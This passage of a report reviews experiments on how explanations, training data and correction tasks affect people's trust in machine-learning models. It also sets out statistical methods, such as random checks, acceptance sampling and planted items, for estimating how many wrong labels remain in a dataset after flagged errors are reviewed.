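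Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested whether seeing good or bad labels changes people's trust in the system that learned from them. They introduced 430 people to "Emotion Reader AI", a website that supposedly recognised facial expressions after training on almost 10,000 labelled photographs. In fact there was no AI behind it. The researchers varied three things, which gave 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 versions of the experiment:

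- **Label quality.** Participants saw a sample of happy and sad faces with their labels. Either every label was right or half of them were wrong.
- **Who did the labelling.** Participants watched a video of a crowd worker labelling faces, saw a labelling feature that they couldn't use, received an invitation to label three faces, or had to label them to continue.
- **The system's results.** Participants saw the system classify two White and two Black people correctly, saw it get both White people right and both Black people wrong, or saw no results.

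The bad labels were easy to notice. Participants rated the data's credibility on a seven-point scale, and correct labels led to ratings 3.15 points higher than bad ones. Who labelled the data made no significant difference to the rating, even when participants had labelled faces themselves.

People who found the data more credible generally thought the system more competent and reliable, which Chen and Sundar call *cognitive trust*. The exception was people who had seen it fail on Black faces. The estimated scores, also out of seven, were:

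| Results that people saw | Data seemed less credible | Middling | More credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| All four people classified correctly | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| Both Black people classified wrongly | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

This pattern makes sense because good labels suggest that a system will work well, but they matter less once people have watched it fail. People may have been reacting to errors in general rather than to racial bias, though, because the biased system got two of its four faces wrong and the unbiased one got none wrong.

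Even after the system showed bias, good labels raised people's emotional trust in it and their stated willingness to follow its advice. Willingness rose by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points. Only cognitive trust did not increase, although the paper's abstract says that credible data doesn't increase trust in general once the system shows bias. The added trust was not justified, because these people had just seen the system misjudge every Black face. Chen and Sundar suggest that participants may have dismissed the errors as a one-off, or given more weight to the training data than to the results.

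Real datasets seldom have half their labels wrong, and a small sample can easily miss errors at lower rates. If 10% of labels are wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain no errors about 12% of the time. At 3.3%, the average that Northcutt and colleagues estimated for test sets, it will contain none about half the time. Flagged examples make a dataset look worse than it is, because the tool picks them for looking wrong. In 20 Newsgroups, where most flags were correct but few labels were wrong, a supervisor who judged the dataset by its flags would trust it far too little.

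A reviewer can spot a wrong label by looking at one photograph, but noticing some flaws, such as racial imbalance, requires some idea of the whole collection. Chen and Sundar mention an earlier study of theirs in which people could not tell racially balanced training data from imbalanced data.

### A description of the data

A written description can include such facts. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) turned datasheets, which dataset creators write for developers, into questions and answers for ordinary users. The answers covered how people collected the data, whom it represented, what it was suitable for and what problems it might have, along with some general information.

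They showed an early version to 17 people, 15 of whom worked outside machine learning. All 17 liked the idea, and 16 thought it could affect their trust in a system. One said it would increase their trust unless there was "missing information or error in the data". Nine had not known that machine-learning systems could be unfair, and one had assumed they were fair because computers are accurate. For people like these, a description of the data might be the first hint that a system can pick up a bias from its data.

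The two machine-learning experts were warier. One worried that a section on possible problems would make people complain about the dataset whether or not the system was fair. Users might react to the existence of a list of problems rather than to its contents. Interviews can't settle this. It would take an experiment comparing the trust of people who read about a minor problem with that of people who read about a serious one.

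Anik and Bunt then showed a fuller version to 27 people, using four imaginary systems. These participants also felt that the explanations affected their trust, and thought explanations mattered most when a system's decisions had serious consequences. Some of the experts again doubted that lay people would understand the information, but the lay people found it clear and useful. All this evidence about trust is self-reported. It shows that people want to know about training data, but not that they can tell a sound dataset from a flawed one by reading about it.

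### Training examples as support for a prediction

Trust in a model can also change when people see the training examples behind its predictions. In *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues asked 22 people, mainly researchers and students, to imagine managing a water company's pipes. In each task, a neural network predicted that a particular pipe would fail in the next year, and the participant decided whether to replace it. The researchers told participants that the prediction was either 90% or 55% accurate, which matched the accuracies of the two networks they had trained.

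Some screens also had a chart of pipes from the training data, listing each pipe's age, size, length and past failures. The chart showed the ten pipes with the highest influence scores for the prediction, the ten with the lowest, or both sets. After each decision, participants rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 9.

Participants trusted the 90% network more than the 55% network on every version of the screen. For the 90% network, showing the ten most influential pipes, alone or with the ten lowest-scoring pipes, raised trust compared with showing no chart. For the 55% network, the charts made no significant difference to trust.

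The pipes increased trust only in the accurate network, which seems to be what a good explanation should do. But participants already knew each network's accuracy, which a supervisor usually doesn't, so they didn't have to work it out from the pipes. With only 22 participants, the experiment might also have missed a modest increase in trust in the poor network. Zhou and colleagues report ratings but not whether people made better decisions about which pipes to replace.

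The researchers describe the most influential pipes as the ones most similar to the pipe in question, although influence and similarity can differ widely. The lowest-scoring pipes are harder to interpret. Influence scores can be negative, so these pipes may have counted most against the prediction, much as CINCER's counter-examples count against a label.

Zhou and colleagues also recorded skin conductance and blood flow in the finger to try to detect trust without asking about it. For the 90% network, showing both sets of pipes lowered some of these measurements. But none of them differed significantly between the two networks, even though people's ratings did, so the measurements are a doubtful substitute for asking people or watching what they do.

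### Training examples and better decisions

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, recorded both the decisions and the opinions of 33 employees of an American national laboratory who identified leaves with the help of a classifier. For each leaf, the classifier suggested a species, and the participant chose whether to follow the suggestion. The classifier suggested the correct species for 20 of the 27 leaves in each round, so someone who always followed it would have been right 74% of the time.

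In most rounds, participants also saw similar leaves from the training data, some from the suggested species and some from species that the classifier might confuse with it. The leaves appeared either as photographs or as *rose charts*, in which the length of each petal represents one of the 14 measurements that the classifier used. Each participant saw both formats, in three different arrangements, and also completed rounds without examples. After every decision, they learned whether the classifier had been right.

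When the examples were photographs, participants made nearly perfect decisions, accepting fewer wrong suggestions and rejecting fewer correct ones than without examples. With rose charts, they also accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but it was unclear whether they rejected fewer correct ones. People with a background in data analysis or machine learning did not do clearly better than the others, which is encouraging for supervisors without that background.

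The rose charts were the more faithful explanation because they showed exactly the measurements that the classifier had used, while the photographs contained details that the classifier was never given. The photographs probably worked better because participants could compare the leaves themselves without having to understand the classifier. This comparison is a good way to catch a wrong prediction, and it would probably help with a wrong label too. But it gives people much less reason to trust or distrust the model in general, because they can see that two leaves match without learning how the classifier compared them.

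Yang and colleagues call a good decision "appropriate trust", which this report defines as appropriate reliance. They measured stated trust separately, with a slider from −100 to 100 that participants could move at any time. Learning whether the classifier had been right strongly affected which way participants moved the slider, while having an explanation made only a small difference. Someone reviewing training labels would rarely get such feedback, because supervisors are asked about labels when nobody knows the right answer.

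### Correcting a system's mistakes

Reviewing flags also involves correcting errors, which could affect trust whatever the explanation. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) describes an experiment with 153 crowd workers, who looked at 90 photographs on which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Some only said whether the boxes were right. Others deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, believing that the system would learn from their corrections after each round of 30 photographs. In fact, the researchers had prepared all the results in advance, so that the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% in one version, fell from 90% to 70% in another, and stayed at 80% in a third.

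People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether it improved, got worse or stayed the same. They noticed the changes in accuracy, but this had no significant effect on their trust. The researchers suspect that people remember errors better when they have to spend time fixing them, while they move past correct results quickly.

The lower trust was unjustified, since people who made corrections saw the same results as people who didn't. But every version of the system made 18 mistakes in 90 photographs, so accuracy was always 80% and only the timing of the mistakes differed. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that corrections lower trust at other levels of accuracy. A more accurate system might have earned more trust, even from people who had to correct it.

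*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reported three more experiments. The first used the face photographs again, with accuracy fixed at 80%, to separate the effect of correcting the system from the effect of believing that it was learning. Some of the 107 crowd workers only judged the boxes, and others also corrected them. Within each group, some believed that the system would update and others did not.

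This belief made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse, but their trust was not significantly lower, and the difference in their estimates of its accuracy was not quite significant. The abstract says that feedback lowered both trust and estimated accuracy, which fits the 2020 results better than these. The new experiment was only partly independent of the earlier one, because two of its four groups came from it. In all four groups, estimates of accuracy fell between the first round and the last, although the system's actual accuracy did not change.

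The second experiment used short passages from history and computer science textbooks. A classifier predicted which subject each passage came from and listed the five words that had contributed most to its prediction. The researchers had sabotaged the classifier so that it counted "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as evidence for history. The 144 crowd workers either reviewed its output without giving feedback, corrected its predictions and rated the five words, or did both and also chose better words. The classifier's accuracy was again 80% in every round.

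Neither kind of feedback significantly affected trust, estimated accuracy or how relevant people found the words. In every group, people thought the classifier became more accurate from one round to the next, although it did not. The third experiment repeated this with 94 computing students and varied the order of the passages, in case the original order had created the impression of improvement. Feedback again made no significant difference, and the students also thought the classifier had improved by the last round.

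Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how subjective the task is. A face's location is a matter of fact, so redrawing the box around it feels like fixing a mistake. Which words in a passage are most relevant is partly a matter of opinion, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the classifier one's own judgment.

The researchers acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate this explanation. Unlike the face tasks, the textbook tasks also gave reasons for each prediction. The people who corrected only the classifier's predictions were fixing objective errors, because every passage clearly came from one subject or the other, and they trusted the classifier no less than people who gave no feedback.

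The effort of correcting errors may explain the results better. Redrawing a box takes much longer than approving one, so errors stand out. Changing "history" to "computer science" takes hardly any time. Choosing better words takes longer, but people could do this for both correct and wrong predictions. If this is right, a supervisor who retypes whole lines of handwriting might underrate whatever produced them, while one who changes labels with a single tap should have little of this problem.

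The mistakes in flagged labels usually come from the people who labelled the data, so a memorable correction might lower trust in the dataset and perhaps raise trust in the tool that found the error. The studies using photographs and textbook passages can't test this, because their participants were always correcting the system itself.

### Debugging as training

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether practice at finding errors makes people better judges of when to rely on a system. In the study, 234 crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. They first judged each review alone, then saw an AI system's answer, with LIME highlights on ten words or parts of words, and could change their own. They judged ten reviews before a training exercise and ten after it, and the AI judged eight correctly in each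 set.

In the exercise, participants debugged the AI's output for eight further reviews. They adjusted highlights that seemed wrong, said whether the AI's answer was correct, and then learned what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews without debugging or feedback. The people who did the debugging changed as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 67% | 63% |
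| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 68% | 66% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

After debugging, participants were less willing to accept the AI's good advice and no better at resisting its bad advice. Both should have improved if debugging had taught them when to rely on the AI. Their stated trust fell slightly, but not significantly.

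The exercise may not have caused these changes, because they were not significantly different from those in the control group. Participants may have been tired, since the study took 51 minutes on average and the researchers had planned for 30. The order of the exercise made no significant difference either, although the researchers suspected that seeing the AI's weaknesses early would put people off. In the group that started with the AI's worst output, the rate of switching to good advice fell from 43% to 29%.

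The debugging exercise, which He and colleagues intended to give a balanced view of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, also made the AI look less accurate than it was. The AI was wrong about half of the eight reviews used for debugging but only a fifth of the others. Participants already underestimated it, guessing that it had got 5.8 out of ten right when it had got eight. A batch of flagged examples is unrepresentative in the same way, which is another reason to show supervisors some randomly chosen examples.

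### More explanation for a discriminatory model

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) gave people a model that no reasonable person should accept, which none of the experiments above did. The model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, using a single rule that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

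*Trust junk* is explanatory material that increases trust without any meaningful connection to how the model works. The researchers varied how much of it people saw, though everything on the screen was true. All 83 participants saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and a note saying that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. Some also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. Others saw those statistics plus charts comparing the candidate's scores with everyone else's, and short profiles of three similar candidates from the training data.

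Each participant judged whether eight candidates would pass. People who saw all the material agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and they followed it more often when they should not have. They also rated their trust in it higher, averaging 25.3 on the questionnaire, compared with 16.8 for people who saw the least material. The accuracy statistics alone did not raise trust significantly.

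The people who saw the least were also more likely than either of the other groups to raise a concern about race or gender (12 of 28 did), and they gave the model lower ratings for racial fairness. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. Only three of the 83 participants partly identified what the model based its predictions on, and nobody identified it completely.

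The similar candidates could not have helped much. The researchers chose them by overall similarity, which the model's rule did not use, and showed whether they had actually passed rather than what the model had predicted. This helped to hide that the model predicted a fail for every Black man. Because the charts and the similar candidates always appeared together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the higher trust.

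### Why the results differ

Taken together, these experiments seem to show that explanations make people trust a model more, less, more appropriately or no differently. Much of the disagreement disappears when one compares what people saw, what they had to do and what the researchers measured:

| Material | What people saw | What they did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional expressions | A sample of labels, then up to four results | Answered questions | Stated trust rose with label quality, but belief in the system's competence did not once it had visibly failed |
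| Water pipes | Training pipes and the model's accuracy | Decided whether to replace a pipe | Stated trust rose, but only for the accurate model |
| Leaves | Similar training leaves, and later the right answer | Followed or rejected suggestions | Decisions improved |
| Faces in photographs | Boxes without reasons | Corrected the boxes | Stated trust fell in 2020, but not significantly in 2026 |
| Textbook passages | A prediction and five words | Corrected predictions or chose words | Feedback made no significant difference |
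| Hotel reviews | Highlighted words, then the right answer | Corrected the highlights | Reliance fell, but no more clearly than in the control group |
| Bar exam | Accuracy, charts and similar candidates | Predicted who would pass | Trust in a bad model rose, and so did agreement with it |

The leaf and bar exam tasks contrast most clearly because participants saw similar training cases in both. They could check a suggestion about a leaf by eye, but they couldn't see from a candidate's profile whether that person would pass the exam. They had to judge how reasonable the prediction seemed, and more information made it seem more reasonable.

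The two models also failed in different ways. The leaf classifier made separate mistakes, which a few well-chosen examples could expose one at a time, while the bar exam model's fault was a pattern across candidates. To reveal that pattern, the display would have had to show two candidates with almost identical records, one of them a Black man, who received opposite predictions. CINCER's counter-examples are meant to expose this kind of conflict, which can't be done by showing only cases that agree.

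The task probably affected trust as well. Trust tended to fall when people corrected boxes, which drew attention to errors, and to rise when they saw a chart of supporting pipes, which drew attention to reasons for believing the prediction. A review screen combines both, so its overall effect on trust is hard to predict and might well depend on whether supervisors spend more time reading reasons or fixing labels.

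Finally, an experiment can show that trust is justified only if it varies the quality of what people are judging. In the bar exam experiment, the model was equally bad for everyone. This was enough to show that extra material can mislead people, but not whether the same material would have raised trust in a fair model even more. The water-pipe experiment did vary quality, but it told participants what the quality was. The active learning experiment in the previous section came closer, because participants had to work out for themselves which of the two models was better.

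### What people say and what they do

Stated trust and reliance changed together in the bar exam experiment, but often did not in other experiments. In the leaf experiment, the examples greatly improved people's decisions but barely changed the trust they reported on a slider. In the hotel review experiment, people followed good advice less often, but their stated trust hardly changed. Workers in the active learning experiment rated the poor model lower when they saw its reasons, yet agreed with it more often.

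One reason for the difference is that reliance also depends on how accurate people think they are. On average, the hotel-review participants estimated that they had answered about 6.5 questions in ten correctly with the AI's help, and that the AI had answered 5.8 correctly. They had actually answered 6.4 correctly, and the AI eight. Someone who believes they are more accurate than the AI has no reason to defer to it, even if they think it fairly trustworthy.

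The names of the measures can also be confusing. Chen and Sundar measured "behavioural trust" by asking people whether they would follow the system's advice, though nobody in the experiment had to follow it. Yang and colleagues measured "appropriate trust" by recording what people did.

A supervisor's trust in a dataset could also differ from their reliance on it. One supervisor might say that they distrust the labels but use them anyway because the deadline is tomorrow. Another might rate the dataset highly but still insist on a full review because the model will help to choose medical treatments. Anyone who looked only at their questionnaire answers would misjudge how much each of them relies on the data.

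### The decision nobody was asked to make

No participants in these experiments reviewed flags that came with explanations and then accepted or rejected the dataset, or the model trained on it. The closest is the study by Adebayo and colleagues, whose participants decided whether classifiers were fit to sell but did not check any training labels.

A direct test of Teso and colleagues' claim would need at least two datasets, one with few wrong labels and one with many. Each supervisor would review the same number of flags from one dataset, with or without counter-examples, and then choose between releasing the dataset and paying for a full review. Their bonus would depend on choosing correctly. The researchers would also have to control the share of correct flags, because people might otherwise judge the dataset by how often the tool was right.

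Suppose, with invented figures, that supervisors who saw no counter-examples released the good dataset 70% of the time and the bad one 50% of the time. If counter-examples raised these figures to 85% and 65%, supervisors would trust the data more, but their trust would be no more justified, because the gap would still be 20 percentage points. If the figures became 75% and 30%, supervisors would release fewer datasets overall but be much better at telling the two apart. Testing trust in the model would require separately comparing classifiers that differ in accuracy on new cases, since a clean dataset can still produce a poor classifier.

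## What a set of reviewed flags can justify

A supervisor who has worked through several hundred explained flags knows a lot about those examples. Getting from there to justified trust in the whole dataset, or in the classifier trained on it, takes an argument with four premises:

1. The explanations are faithful, so the supervisor has seen what really caused the flags.
2. The supervisor can tell good reasons from bad ones.
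3. The flagged examples are a fair guide to the examples that nobody flagged.
4. The supervisor's trust follows the evidence, and would have been different if the data or the model had been better or worse.

Teso and colleagues' claim needs something like all four premises, though they don't set it out this way. The premise about unflagged examples is the weakest, because it can fail even when the tool, the explanation and the supervisor all do well.

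### Faithful reasons and competent judges

Researchers can test whether an influence score is faithful by changing the training data and retraining the model. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reweights the training examples, resumes training from a saved state in the same data order, and compares the results with the scores' predictions. The scores' validity depended on the training recipe, so a team that changes its recipe would have to repeat the check.

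An accurate score can still produce an incomplete explanation. CINCER considers only counter-examples whose recorded label matches the classifier's prediction. If the classifier predicts "7" for an example labeled "1", the supervisor will see an earlier "7". The pair is easy to understand, but the supervisor would never see an earlier "9", even if it did more to lower the probability of "1".

The supervisor also needs to know roughly what a good reason looks like. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies texts by counting commas, and anyone who thinks commas are irrelevant can object to it. They argue that when a task requires expert knowledge, a lay person can't gain trust from a model's reasoning, however simple the model is. Most people would have this problem with heartbeats, though not with digits.

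### One set of flags, three datasets

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 800 have wrong labels. A tool flags 750 examples, and 600 of those have wrong labels. The supervisor reviews every flag without making a mistake, corrects the 600 wrong labels and leaves the other 150 alone.

The tool has found three quarters of the errors, about the share that CINCER detected in simulations. But 80% of the labels the supervisor sees are wrong, compared with 8% in the original dataset. A supervisor who took the flags as typical would trust the original dataset far too little. Fixing 600 errors might also lead a supervisor to trust the cleaned dataset too much, since 200 of the 9,250 examples they never saw are still mislabeled.

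The reviewed flags can't reveal that number. The same 750 flags, with the same 600 errors, could have come from very different datasets:

| Wrong labels at the start | Errors the supervisor corrects | Share of errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 600 | 97% | 20 |
| 800 | 600 | 75% | 200 |
| 2,600 | 600 | 23% | 2,000 |

The supervisor's experience would be the same in all three cases. Counter-examples offer only limited help. They come from the data that the tool accepted, so a mislabelled one proves that the tool missed some errors. But the tool picks them because they conflict with a flagged example, so the share that are mislabelled is not a reliable estimate of the error rate in the rest of the accepted data.

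Teso and colleagues could calculate their detection rate only because they had corrupted the labels themselves. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) also distinguishes simulated errors, which allow automatic scoring, from real ones, whose total nobody knows.

Flags can miss a large share of the errors in a dataset. *CLEANANERCorp* (2024) reports that confident learning flagged 1,945 issues in ANERcorp, a collection of Arabic text in which annotators marked names. By the end of a complete re-annotation, the researchers had corrected or added 9,605 labels. Even if every flag was right and corresponded to one label, the flags covered only about a fifth of the problems. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that up to 66% of potentially recoverable missing object labels in images remained undetected.

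Northcutt and colleagues measured the gap for ImageNet. Experts reviewed one unflagged image from each of its 1,000 categories and one flagged image from each category that had any. They spent an average of 67 seconds per image, compared with 5 seconds for the crowd workers. They found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, counting their errors raised the estimated error rate for the whole set from 6% to about 20%.

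In more than half of the unflagged images with problems that make up that 20%, the experts thought that both the recorded label and the model's alternative applied. Only 3.2% of all unflagged images clearly belonged in the alternative category instead. A team that accepts correct but incomplete labels would count far fewer problems.

### A random check of the unflagged examples

The supervisor can fix this by also checking some examples that the tool did not flag. In the dataset with 800 errors, suppose that the supervisor checks a random 300 of the 9,250 unflagged examples and finds 6 wrong labels. The estimated error rate among unflagged examples is then 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. This gives a best estimate of 185 remaining errors, with a range of about 70 to 400, compared with a true number of 200.

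The interval's limits are the error rates at which the result would start to look surprising. If only 0.7% of labels were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain six or more errors about one time in forty. If 4.3% were wrong, it would contain six or fewer about as rarely. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) recommend this exact calculation in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* because the usual textbook formula works badly when errors are rare. Here the formula would give 0.4% to 3.6%, which makes the data look slightly too good. They also advise against estimating error rates from flagged examples.

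The result of checking 300 examples is reassuring if the team can tolerate 5% of labels being wrong, but it is not enough to tell whether fewer than 1% are wrong. Even finding no errors in 300 would be compatible with an error rate of 1.2%, or about 110 wrong labels. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many examples.

When the team only needs to decide whether to accept the data, it can use *acceptance sampling*, a method from manufacturing. The team chooses in advance how many examples to check and how many errors to allow. Klie and colleagues tried a strict plan on about 25,000 film reviews. The plan was designed to accept data with 1% of labels wrong and reject data with 3% wrong. It required 682 checks, whereas estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would have taken at least 992. But about 2% of the labels were known to be wrong, which is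 between the two limits, so the data was accepted with some random samples and rejected with others.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Amazon that reviewed both flagged labels and a random sample of unflagged ones. The 12,726 labels recorded whether a product description supported a claim, such as that a laptop stand was silver. Seven language models, each with three prompts, voted on every label. Experts reviewed all 1,416 labels that the vote contradicted and found 946 of them wrong. An expert then checked a random 400 of the 11,310 labels that the vote had supported and overturned 12.

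The raw rate of 3% is slightly too high because split votes were overrepresented in the sample. The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous cases and 12 of the 300 split ones. Weighting these results by how common each kind of case was gives a rate of about 2.4%, or roughly 270 errors that the vote missed. The expert's check raised the estimated share of wrong original labels to about 9.5%, from the estimate of 7.4% based on the flags alone.

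Another approach is to estimate the number of missed errors from the overlap between reviewers. Suppose two people independently check the same examples. One finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 40 are the same. The second person caught two thirds of the errors the first person found, so their 50 are probably about two thirds of all the errors, which would make the total about 75. Together they found 70, leaving about five.

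This works only if the reviewers rarely reject correct labels. If each also marked ten correct labels as errors, with no label in common, the same calculation would give 70 × 60 / 40 = 105. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (Chung, Krishnan and Kraska, 2016) found that more elaborate estimators had the same weakness. Its method gives random, overlapping subsets to many reviewers and tracks how often the majority verdict on an example changes, which is less sensitive to one person's mistakes. The method estimates only the errors that reviewers would eventually agree on. If they all think a memo is a letter, more overlap will not reveal the mistake.

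Chung and colleagues also show that a simple random check can be unreliable when errors are rare. In a list of restaurants, only 106 of 367,653 possible pairs were duplicates. A 2% sample would contain about two of them on average, and the estimates varied greatly between samples.

### Testing the supervisor

All of these calculations depend on the person doing the checking. A team can test that person by mixing in *planted items*, examples whose correct labels it already knows. Some should have wrong labels, to measure undercorrection, and some should have correct ones, to measure overcorrection. If the team planted only errors, a supervisor who changed every label would seem perfect.

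Planting correct labels among the flags is especially useful because it tests whether the supervisor's trust depends on the evidence. If the tool attaches its usual sort of explanation to these labels and the supervisor changes them, the supervisor is accepting explanations whether or not they are right. Jacovi and colleagues compare such trust to confidence that comes from a model's attractive interface and would stay the same if the model got worse.

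Planted errors matter more in the random check because people tend to overlook rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If 2% of unflagged labels are wrong, a supervisor who has just seen hundreds of correct ones may well miss some of the errors.

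Planting can also reduce this problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a "T" among "L"s in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a "T". Adding 50 displays with a known "T", each followed by feedback, helped students find more of the "T"s in the original displays. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted displays contained it. Airports use a similar system that projects images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags.

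Planted label errors should therefore resemble the real ones. If they are all as obvious as a cat labelled "aeroplane", they won't prepare the supervisor for subtler errors, such as a memo labelled "letter", and the results will overstate how well the supervisor catches real errors.

The results can also correct the estimate. Suppose the supervisor catches 70% of the planted errors and never rejects a correct label. The six errors in the random check then imply a true rate of 2% / 0.7 ≈ 2.9%, or about 260 remaining errors instead of 185. If the supervisor also rejects 1% of correct labels, some of the six were probably not errors, and the estimate becomes

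(0.02 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01) ≈ 1.4%

or about 130. A few planted items can't support such fine adjustments. Catching 14 out of 20 planted errors is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 46% to 88%. It is enough, though, to identify a supervisor who approves almost everything. The team should leave the planted items out of its counts, and must restore the labels it changed.

The team can also decide beforehand what result would make it release the data. The supervisor may still feel more or less confident than the evidence warrants, but the decision will depend on the evidence.

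### Clean labels and a good model

Trust in the model needs separate evidence. Jacovi and colleagues point out that trust based on a model's past performance is trust in how people evaluated it. The test labels have to be right, the test cases have to resemble the ones the model will meet later, and the score has to measure what the model's users care about. Cleaning labels helps only with the first condition.

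For example, Larson and Leach found that models trained on images of the tobacco companies' documents lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy on documents from other sources, while models that used the text lost only 3 or 4. Most of the pages also carry identification codes from the litigation, and features of these codes alone were enough to classify pages with 69% accuracy, so a model could still rely on the codes even after the labels are corrected.

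Wrong test labels can also make a weaker model look best. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on the ImageNet images whose labels reviewers had corrected. NASNet, a large model, came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Such images were too rare to change the ranking on the full test set much, but they could change it in a dataset with more errors.

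A false alarm caused partly by a mislabelled counter-example counts against both the data and the model. After the supervisor corrects the label and the tool retrains the classifier, the evidence about the old classifier no longer applies directly to the new one. The concern about the data remains, because whatever produced that wrong label may have produced others.

### Bad reasons as grounds for rejection

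Teso and colleagues suggest, with good reason, that being able to reject trust may matter more than being able to build it. One clear exception can refute a general claim such as "This classifier judges digits by their shape", but even a thousand sensible explanations can't prove it. Similarly, a supervisor who sees that an earlier example labelled "7" is plainly a "1" knows that the dataset contains an error. That conclusion requires neither a random sample nor the premise about unflagged examples, which is so hard to satisfy when accepting a dataset.

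Some evidence from people supports this. In the experiment with exam problems, Palod and colleagues found that participants accepted fewer answers when they thought certain kinds of explanation were unhelpful, and most of those answers were wrong. When they found the explanations convincing, they were worse at spotting wrong answers.

A harder test comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some classifiers normally and others on images with an added clue, such as a tag, that gave away one of the categories. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants had received a warning about such clues. The median answers were:

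| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Highlights on the image | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, the training examples made people more doubtful about both models by the same amount. Justified distrust would have applied only to the flawed model. Highlights and concept scores did separate the two models by a point, but only people who had both the warning and the concept scores clearly rejected the flawed one. These results are poor support for the idea that people will recognise bad reasons, though medians on a five-point scale are coarse and nobody was reviewing flags.

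An explanation can also display a bad reason that the model didn't use. Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to images and showed them to models that had not learned to use it. The highlights often marked the tag anyway, so a supervisor might have rejected a sound model for a fault it didn't have. *Feature salience* (2026) likewise concludes that such explanations reflect how much a feature stands out rather than how informative it is for the task.

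*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may reveal shortcuts that nobody knew to look for. It evaluates explanations by comparing those of flawed models with those of sound ones, but a supervisor normally has no sound version of the model to compare with.

Even a real fault may not justify rejecting a dataset. Few people expect every label to be right, so one mislabelled "7" matters less than whether there are too many errors. A tool that looks for conflicts will find some in good datasets too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of counter-examples are mislabelled in a bad dataset and 20% in a good one. If the supervisor initially thought the dataset equally likely to be good or bad, seeing one mislabelled counter-example should raise the probability that it is bad only to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 60%.

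That may still be enough reason to delay a release, if a delay would cause few problems and a bad model could do serious harm. The supervisor can use the time to correct the label, look for similar errors and have the tool retrain the classifier. If the fault was a shortcut, such as a word from a message header, the team can remove the word and see whether the predictions change.

Some faults are disqualifying, however rare their effects. Correll and colleagues built a bar exam model that failed every Black man. A faithful statement of the rule behind it would have been enough reason to reject the model, without a random check.
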